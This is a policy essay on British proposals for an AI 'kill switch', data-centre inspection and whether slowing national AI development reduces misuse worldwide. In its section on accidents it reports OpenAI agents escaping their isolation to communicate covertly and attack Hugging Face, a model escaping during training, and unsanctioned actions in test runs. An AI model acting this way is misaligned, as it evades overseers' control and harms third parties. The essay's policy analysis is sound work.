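Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, said the power would also help if someone was developing superintelligence in Britain. The proposed text only partly supports this. The emergency power would cover AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services, so a model that escaped during training, as OpenAI's did, would probably not qualify. The duty to install shutdown equipment would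 apply to training sites, and ministers could close a site that broke that duty.

The Commons debated the clause on 16 June 2026, four days after the US order that switched off Fable. Sobel said that only a handful of data centres would need new equipment, and that some already had it. Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, argued that ministers must be able to switch off dangerous systems. According to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the Bill already let ministers give orders to regulated organisations, including to stop using an AI model and isolate it. He agreed to meet Sobel and Ward. Sobel didn't ask for a vote, and the Bill went to the Lords without the clause.

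Narayan's answer was reasonable for a power company with a faulty AI agent. His power is broader than Sobel's in one respect, because a threat to a computer system is enough to trigger it. But it applies only if the regulated organisation's own systems are in danger. If an AI agent attacked hospitals from a data centre in Slough that was itself working normally, ministers might have to argue about whether the power applied. Sobel's clause would have covered that case more clearly if the model was already in public use.

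### Training sites and serving sites

The effect of shutting down a data centre depends heavily on what it does. Some sites train models, while others mainly serve them, running finished models to answer users' requests. If Britain closed a serving site, the developer could answer British users from Ireland with a barely noticeable delay. Closing the site would still stop an AI agent running only there and deny an attacker the site's computing power, but it wouldn't protect Britain from a model running abroad.

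A training site is harder to replace, because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips working closely together. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would take about a month to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Californian and South Korean laws, and 10,000 would take almost ten months. A regulator could therefore concentrate its inspections on a few large sites.

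Work can still move after an inspector arrives. Developers regularly save a copy of an unfinished model so they can resume after a fault. If the saved files came to 10 terabytes, a fast connection of 100 gigabits a second could send them abroad in less than 15 minutes. The developer would then need enough spare chips somewhere else, which might take months to find. A host country can therefore interrupt a training run, but it can stop the project only if other hosts refuse to take it. (The next section examines how much AI activity would move in this way.)

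Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from serving users. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it according to the results. Much of the computing goes into generating those attempts, which looks similar to answering users. To tell them apart, an inspector would need the operator's records as well as its electricity readings. A developer could also spread the work across several countries.

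### Conditions for hosting

A government can set conditions when it grants a data centre planning permission or a grid connection. It could require the operator to declare training runs above a certain size, admit inspectors, report escapes by AI models and test a shutdown procedure every year. These conditions would cover work before a model's release, which most market-access rules can't easily do. They would be useful in Britain only if developers trained frontier models there, but most AI compute is in the United States and China.

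Governments that want to attract data centres may be reluctant to ask much of developers. According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates used its money, energy and geopolitical position to bargain for access to advanced models and a place in OpenAI's Stargate programme. Forethought similarly recommends that smaller states host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access. A government could ask for inspection rights in the same negotiation, although a developer with several offers might choose a less demanding host.

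In August 2026, the Labour MP Richard Burgon proposed a motion for a moratorium on new AI data centres, mainly because of their environmental, health and local effects. Twenty MPs had signed it, according to UK Parliament. A moratorium would address those concerns but leave Britain with fewer machines it could inspect or switch off.

A country that hosts data centres is still subject to American control. The United States can attach conditions to the export of Nvidia chips and order an American developer to stop serving foreigners from any data centre. The host could seize the data centre, but if the developer had encrypted the model's weights and kept the keys in California, the host would have the chips without a usable copy of the model.

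## Does slowing AI development at home reduce misuse worldwide?

A government could order the operator of a training site in its territory to slow down, but attackers could then use models from countries that had not slowed down. For this reason, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a UK government minister, argued in the House of Lords in September 2026 that slowing AI development in Britain would do little to reduce misuse worldwide.

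Anthropic has similarly said that a pause by one AI company "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*) but wouldn't start the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, adds a geopolitical reason: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026) quotes and disputes that line in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Reynolds's warning about losing access to frontier models also assumes that other countries will keep building them.

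The argument has four premises:

1. Attackers can use models from any country.
2. The harm they do crosses borders.
3. If development stops in one country, it continues in others.
4. A country that holds back loses defences, skills and influence.

If the first three claims are true, slowing AI development at home does little to reduce misuse. We need the fourth to show that slowing down is a bad idea, since a government might still accept a small benefit if there were no downsides.

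### Leakage and the best available model

Leakage is the share of an activity stopped in one country that reappears in another. If a government cuts AI development by an amount *D* and the leakage is *L*, the worldwide reduction is

*D* × (1 − *L*)

Suppose a country cuts its AI development by 40 units a year (these figures are invented). If 70% of that work moves abroad, worldwide development falls by only 12 units. If all of it moves, worldwide development doesn't fall at all.

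The idea of leakage comes from climate economics. When Europe charges its steelmakers for carbon dioxide, some steel production may move to countries with no charge. Lower European demand for oil and coal also reduces their price, so other countries burn more. Leakage is the resulting rise in foreign emissions as a share of the domestic cut. In 2014 Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled 25 studies, mostly simulations, and found typical leakage of 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%, when countries didn't tax carbon-heavy imports. Mustafa Babiker's 2005 model produced leakage of 130% under some assumptions about how heavy industry competes, which would mean that a domestic cut raises world emissions.

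Studies of what companies did are mostly reassuring. In *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (2022), Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had pushed emissions abroad between 2007 and 2014, although free permits protected many companies from the full cost. However, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found in 2015 that countries with targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, imported about 8% more carbon in goods from countries without targets.

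With leakage of 14%, the country in the example would remove more than 34 of its 40 units from the world. It would be a mistake to conclude that it had cut misuse by anything like as much. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so the total is what matters. Misuse depends more on the best model that attackers can get. If *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the abilities of all the models within their reach, the level that matters is

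*A* = max(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ)

Removing any model below the maximum leaves *A* unchanged, even if leakage is zero. Suppose three laboratories in different countries are about to release open-weight models with these scores.

| Invented scores | Best new model attackers can get |
|---|---|
| All three release (80, 70 and 60) | 80 |
| The government of the third laboratory stops it | 80 |
| The government of the leading laboratory stops it | 70 |

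If open models improve by two points a month, stopping the leading laboratory delays attackers by five months, while stopping the third laboratory doesn't delay them.

The comparison with carbon also fails because anyone can copy a model in minutes, while a factory that moves abroad has to be rebuilt. In addition, a laboratory that learns from a foreign leader may slow down when the leader does, whereas Indian steelmakers don't make less steel when European steelmakers close. Leakage in AI could therefore be negative, meaning that a domestic slowdown would also slow development abroad and be more effective than it looks.

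### What attackers use

The evidence for the first premise became much stronger in autumn 2026. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC saw faster, cheaper and more persistent attacks but no new methods. CrowdStrike similarly found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

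These attackers seem to care about price and freedom from monitoring as much as ability. A gang trying stolen passwords on 10,000 websites doesn't need the best model in the world, so losing it would hardly affect them. *A* therefore overstates what a government could achieve against ordinary crime, because even stopping the leading laboratory might not matter much. The best model may matter more to someone who needs expert help with a pathogen, since a slightly weaker one may leave out the step they can't work out themselves.

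The resold accounts complicate the first premise a little, because they give attackers access to closed American models. But the developer can still find and close these accounts, so better customer checks at OpenAI or Anthropic would reduce misuse in every country without slowing development.

### The lag of open-weight models

Stopping a closed developer does less to reduce misuse if an open model with the same abilities is about to appear anyway. The available estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones measure slightly different things. Amodei's is the longest. He puts Chinese models six to 12 months behind American ones, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This is an executive's judgement, and it covers Chinese models in general, not just open ones.

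| Who made the estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open and best closed models, early 2026 | 4 on average |
| AI Security Institute | Open and closed models on cyber tasks, most of 2025 | 6–10 |
| AI Security Institute | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models on cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4–7 |
| US government evaluators | GLM-5.2 and an American model, July 2026 | About 6 |
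| Dario Amodei | Chinese and American models, November 2026 | 6–12 |

The institute's two figures are the most useful here because they measure an ability that attackers want and show the lag getting shorter. Half a year is a reasonable estimate of the lag. A developer can tune a model to do well on public tests, so the lag in real attacks may be somewhat longer.

This supports the first premise, but it also means that when a closed developer announces new abilities, defenders have a few months to use them before attackers can.

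### How much of the harm crosses borders

Cyberattacks cross borders easily. In November, hackers targeted software used by supermarkets across Europe, and some British meat suppliers' fridges warmed up overnight, Nation.Cymru reports. Whether or not the hackers used AI, a rule for British developers would not have protected those suppliers. An engineered pathogen would spread across borders too.

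Other misuse is much more local. A teenager who makes sexual images of a classmate usually lives in the same town as the victim, and a violent ex-partner who uses AI to track someone down is often in the same country. The model may still be foreign, so slowing British developers wouldn't help these victims either. But the police can find the offender, so the second premise is a poor reason to give up on domestic law.

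### What a six-week delay does

The third premise is harder to test because no government has yet slowed its frontier developers on purpose. The closest example is a company's decision. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run (pre-training) of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, modeled the effect of a 42-day delay at one of the leading developers. Lifland writes that dangerous capabilities arrived a median of two to three days later in the model, or 5% to 7% of the developer's delay, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

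Anthropic's other research continued, so the company probably lost much less than six weeks of progress. This estimate therefore doesn't measure leakage, though it could easily be misread as leakage of more than 90%. It is also of very little use for predicting what would happen if the US government stopped research at every American developer. It does suggest that delaying a single training run is a weak way to slow AI down.

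The same group expects much more from a waiting period, during which a developer can't use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has promised to try 14 days. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60- to 90-day period, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of wide ranges and come from a forecasting model that assumes AI will speed up its own development. The comparison makes sense even to someone who doubts the exact numbers, because a waiting period also slows every later step.

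A slowdown in the United States would probably slow China too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (use as a source of training data for their own models), and worse algorithms and models to steal. If half of Chinese laboratories' progress came from American work (an invented share), a one-year American slowdown would delay them by about six months. The delay would also affect attackers who rely on Chinese open models.

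Even so, the group doesn't think the United States could make AI safe alone. Lifland expects that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

None of this helps a smaller state much. Mistral and Cohere are below the frontier, so foreign laboratories have much less to gain from copying them and would lose little if the two companies stopped. London matters more because Google DeepMind works there, but Google could move the work to California. The third premise is therefore much stronger coming from a British minister than from an American one.

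### What a country gives up

The fourth premise confuses building AI with using it. In two pilot schemes, the UK government used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems, according to ITPro. The officials needed a good model, but it didn't have to be British. A country that stopped all training at home could still buy access to the same models.

Buying AI from abroad works only while foreign suppliers are willing to sell. Britain can't take this for granted after an American order switched off Fable in June and the White House asked in September for new models to be kept from British testers. Narayan has said that if the state can't control the technologies on which the country depends, its people can't either. Even a second-rate domestic developer gives a country some protection against losing foreign access, and a government that slows that developer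 down reduces the protection.

Britain would probably risk losing skilled researchers as well. People who have trained large models are good at testing them, and they can easily find work in San Francisco. The number who would leave depends heavily on the policy. A limit on the largest training runs would affect few British researchers, while a general moratorium would affect nearly all of them.

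The claim about influence is the weakest. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Lloyd told the Lords in June that "the UK is determined to shape AI and not be shaped by it". Britain has shaped AI mainly by testing it, as with Anthropic's filters, and didn't need a rival model to do so.

Anthropic's strategy also suggests that influence doesn't require being first. The company describes a "race to the top", in which it shows that a responsible practice is possible and other developers copy it. This would be harder from tenth place, but the blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei admits a company can do it from second.

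### The country with the best open models

China is the clearest exception to the argument, because Chinese laboratories publish nearly all the up-to-date open models. The laboratory that scores 80 in the earlier table is Chinese. Tencent removed offensive cyber functions from Hy4 before releasing it, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model. Both decisions limited what attackers in every country could download, which a British or French order to slow training can't currently do.

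Even the Chinese government can't recall published models, so it can slow the rise of *A* but not reverse it. Stopping one laboratory wouldn't be enough if another Chinese company released a similar model a few weeks later. If every Chinese developer stopped, developers elsewhere would have a good chance of taking their users, which is ordinary leakage.

The exception could one day apply to a smaller state. If Mistral published the best open-weight model in the world, the French government could reduce misuse everywhere by delaying Mistral's next model or having its most dangerous abilities removed. Lloyd's argument would then be wrong for France. A government should check how its own developers' models rank before repeating the argument, and check again every few months, since the rankings change quickly.

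### Accidents and loss of control

A frontier developer can also cause harm without anyone misusing its models. In the attack on Hugging Face in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate through a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days before anyone noticed, and about 700 of them carried out the attack, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner left models with internet access during tests, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

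For accidents, the leakage formula works better than the maximum, because every project adds its own chance of going wrong. It needs one change. The developer that takes over the work may be more careful or less careful than the one that stopped. If foreign work is *r* times as dangerous as domestic work, the reduction in risk is

*D* × (1 − *r* × *L*)

In the earlier example, 40 units of work are cut at home and 70% of that work, or 28 units, moves abroad. If foreign developers are just as safe, the world avoids the risk from the other 12 units. If they are twice as dangerous, the 28 units carry as much risk as 56 units at home, so the slowdown adds 16 units' worth of risk and makes an accident more likely. If only 20% of the work moved abroad, the slowdown would remove 24 units' worth of risk, even with foreign developers twice as dangerous. A government that wants fewer accidents therefore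 has to know who would take over the work and how they run their tests.

Such an accident could happen in Britain even if the country had no frontier developer of its own. The AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions in its own test runs. Isolating test networks better would be a better way to prevent the next accident than slowing development, because it deals with the same problem without sending work abroad. A power to shut down a data centre in an emergency would also help with an accident on British soil without slowing development the rest of the time.

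### Restraint as a step towards a treaty

The third premise assumes that other countries' plans stay the same whatever one country does. Lifland disagrees, and wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, if the talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

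Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted an agreement that the two countries might sign. The draft, which the Conjecture and ControlAI proposal also uses, would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research while keeping today's safe applications available. Much of it covers verification because the parties don't trust each other.

Restraint could reduce harm more by making a treaty more likely than through its direct effect, even if a treaty remains unlikely. Suppose a pause would directly prevent 1% of the expected harm and add 5 percentage points to the chance of a treaty that prevents 40% of it. The added chance of a treaty would then prevent 2% of the expected harm, twice the pause's direct effect. These numbers are invented, and most of the disagreement is about how much a pause would raise the chance of a treaty. Sceptics would put that increase near zero. *On restraining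 AI development for the sake of safety* is also fairly pessimistic, but warns against ruling out an extraordinary effort, because political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

A smaller state has less to offer. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain and to monitor the resources needed to build it. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed a similar law in the US Congress. Bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government support. If this one passed, Britain would give up little, because nobody there seems close to building superintelligence, so the law wouldn't impress Beijing or Washington much. But Britain would already have a law in place if a treaty were agreed.

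Britain could probably contribute more by working on verification, the part the superpowers will find hardest. The government said in October this emerging field would be important for reducing serious AI risks, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026).

### What defenders can do with extra time

The AI Futures Project published a plan in July for delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group reasons that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. On this view, a slowdown is useful even if development eventually continues everywhere, provided people use the time to prepare.

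Whether a delay helps cyber defence depends on which release is delayed. Suppose a closed model released in March can find a certain kind of software flaw, an open-weight model can do the same by July, and hospitals need until September to fix their software. Hospitals are exposed for two months. If the closed developer releases its model a month later, the open-weight model and the repairs will probably also come a month later, so hospitals are still exposed for two months. If the open-weight developer waits an extra month, or hospitals get the closed model a month before everyone else, their exposure falls to one month.

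Giving defenders early access to new models is a good substitute for a general slowdown. Google said it would give only vetted security experts access to a new Gemini model, to keep it from hackers, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

A general delay helps with work that doesn't depend on the newest model, such as replacing old equipment or changing encryption. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, told the BBC in December that "we've built ourselves on tech on the cheap" and called for urgent upgrades. These take years, so an extra two or three days would hardly help, but an extra two years might help a great deal.

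Anthropic is using its own six weeks to improve security. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, Mathur reports. These security measures may matter more for misuse than the delay, because a thief who copied a frontier model's weights could immediately give attackers capabilities they would otherwise have to wait about six months to get.

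### Why the argument doesn't count against rules on use

Even if all four premises are true and slowing AI development in Britain is pointless, the government could still decide how British hospitals, banks and water companies use AI. The argument depends on leakage, where restricted activity moves abroad. Rules for organisations that use AI cause very little leakage, because hospitals can't relocate to another country.

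Such rules can also protect people from foreign attackers, whether they use an American model or a Chinese one. If a bank has to hold a large payment to a new account for a day, a customer fooled by a cloned voice has time to ring the real person.

At a press conference in October, a reporter asked Narayan whether domestic safeguards were futile without closer alignment with the United States. He said that Britain had to work internationally but that its own measures were "an important part of the toolkit", according to LBC. His government has pursued such measures. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that in September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The month after Lloyd's statement, the government proposed the clause on AI suppliers that Smith thinks goes too far.

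People who oppose regulation in general sometimes argue that other countries will build AI anyway. This is a fair objection to stopping AI training in Britain, but it is irrelevant to whether power companies should report near misses.

### Slowing down or spending on defence

Governments that reject a slowdown usually promise better defences instead. Narayan wants Britain to become one of the hardest countries in the world to attack using AI, but it is not there yet. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in December that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "AI-enabled". Some of the department's services were still offline a week after the attack. About 100 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, have warned in an open letter that AI-run attacks will become more common within months.

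Defence works against every model, wherever it comes from. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 serious attacks a year on a country, 5% succeed, and each success costs £10 million. The country loses £500 million a year. It can spend £200 million on upgrades that reduce the success rate to 2%, or accept £200 million in lost output to slow a developer at home.

| Invented figures, £ million a year | Losses from attacks | Saving, after the £200 million cost |
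|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 500 | 0 |
| Upgrade defences | 200 | 100 |
| Slow a developer that is below the best open model | 500 | −200 |
| Slow the leading open-weight developer (success rate falls to 4%) | 400 | −100 |

Defence is clearly the better option here, even for the country with the leading open-weight developer. But the last row includes only that country's savings. If the slowdown reduces losses by £100 million in each of 20 similar countries, it is worth £2 billion worldwide. The country that bears the cost gets only a twentieth of the benefit, so it will tend to do too little unless others offer it something in return. This gives smaller states a stronger reason to negotiate with China over open-weight models than to slow their own developers.

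The NCSC's November findings also favour defence, because the agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. Much of that practice is cheap. Horne advised the public to update their phones, use passkeys and two-step verification, and back up their data, and the NCSC offers organisations a free early-warning service.

Stronger defences in one country can also shift attacks to another, since criminals who can't hack a British hospital may try one in Kenya. Some spending avoids this, such as paying British officials to look for flaws in software that hospitals everywhere use. If they find a flaw and the software company fixes it, the Kenyan hospital gets the same update.

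Biological attacks are the hardest to defend against. Detection laboratories, stocks of masks and faster vaccines would all help, and a smaller state can pay for them without anyone's permission. But for this risk, keeping one dangerous ability out of the best open-weight model might save more lives than any of these measures, and the Chinese government is currently best placed to order that.
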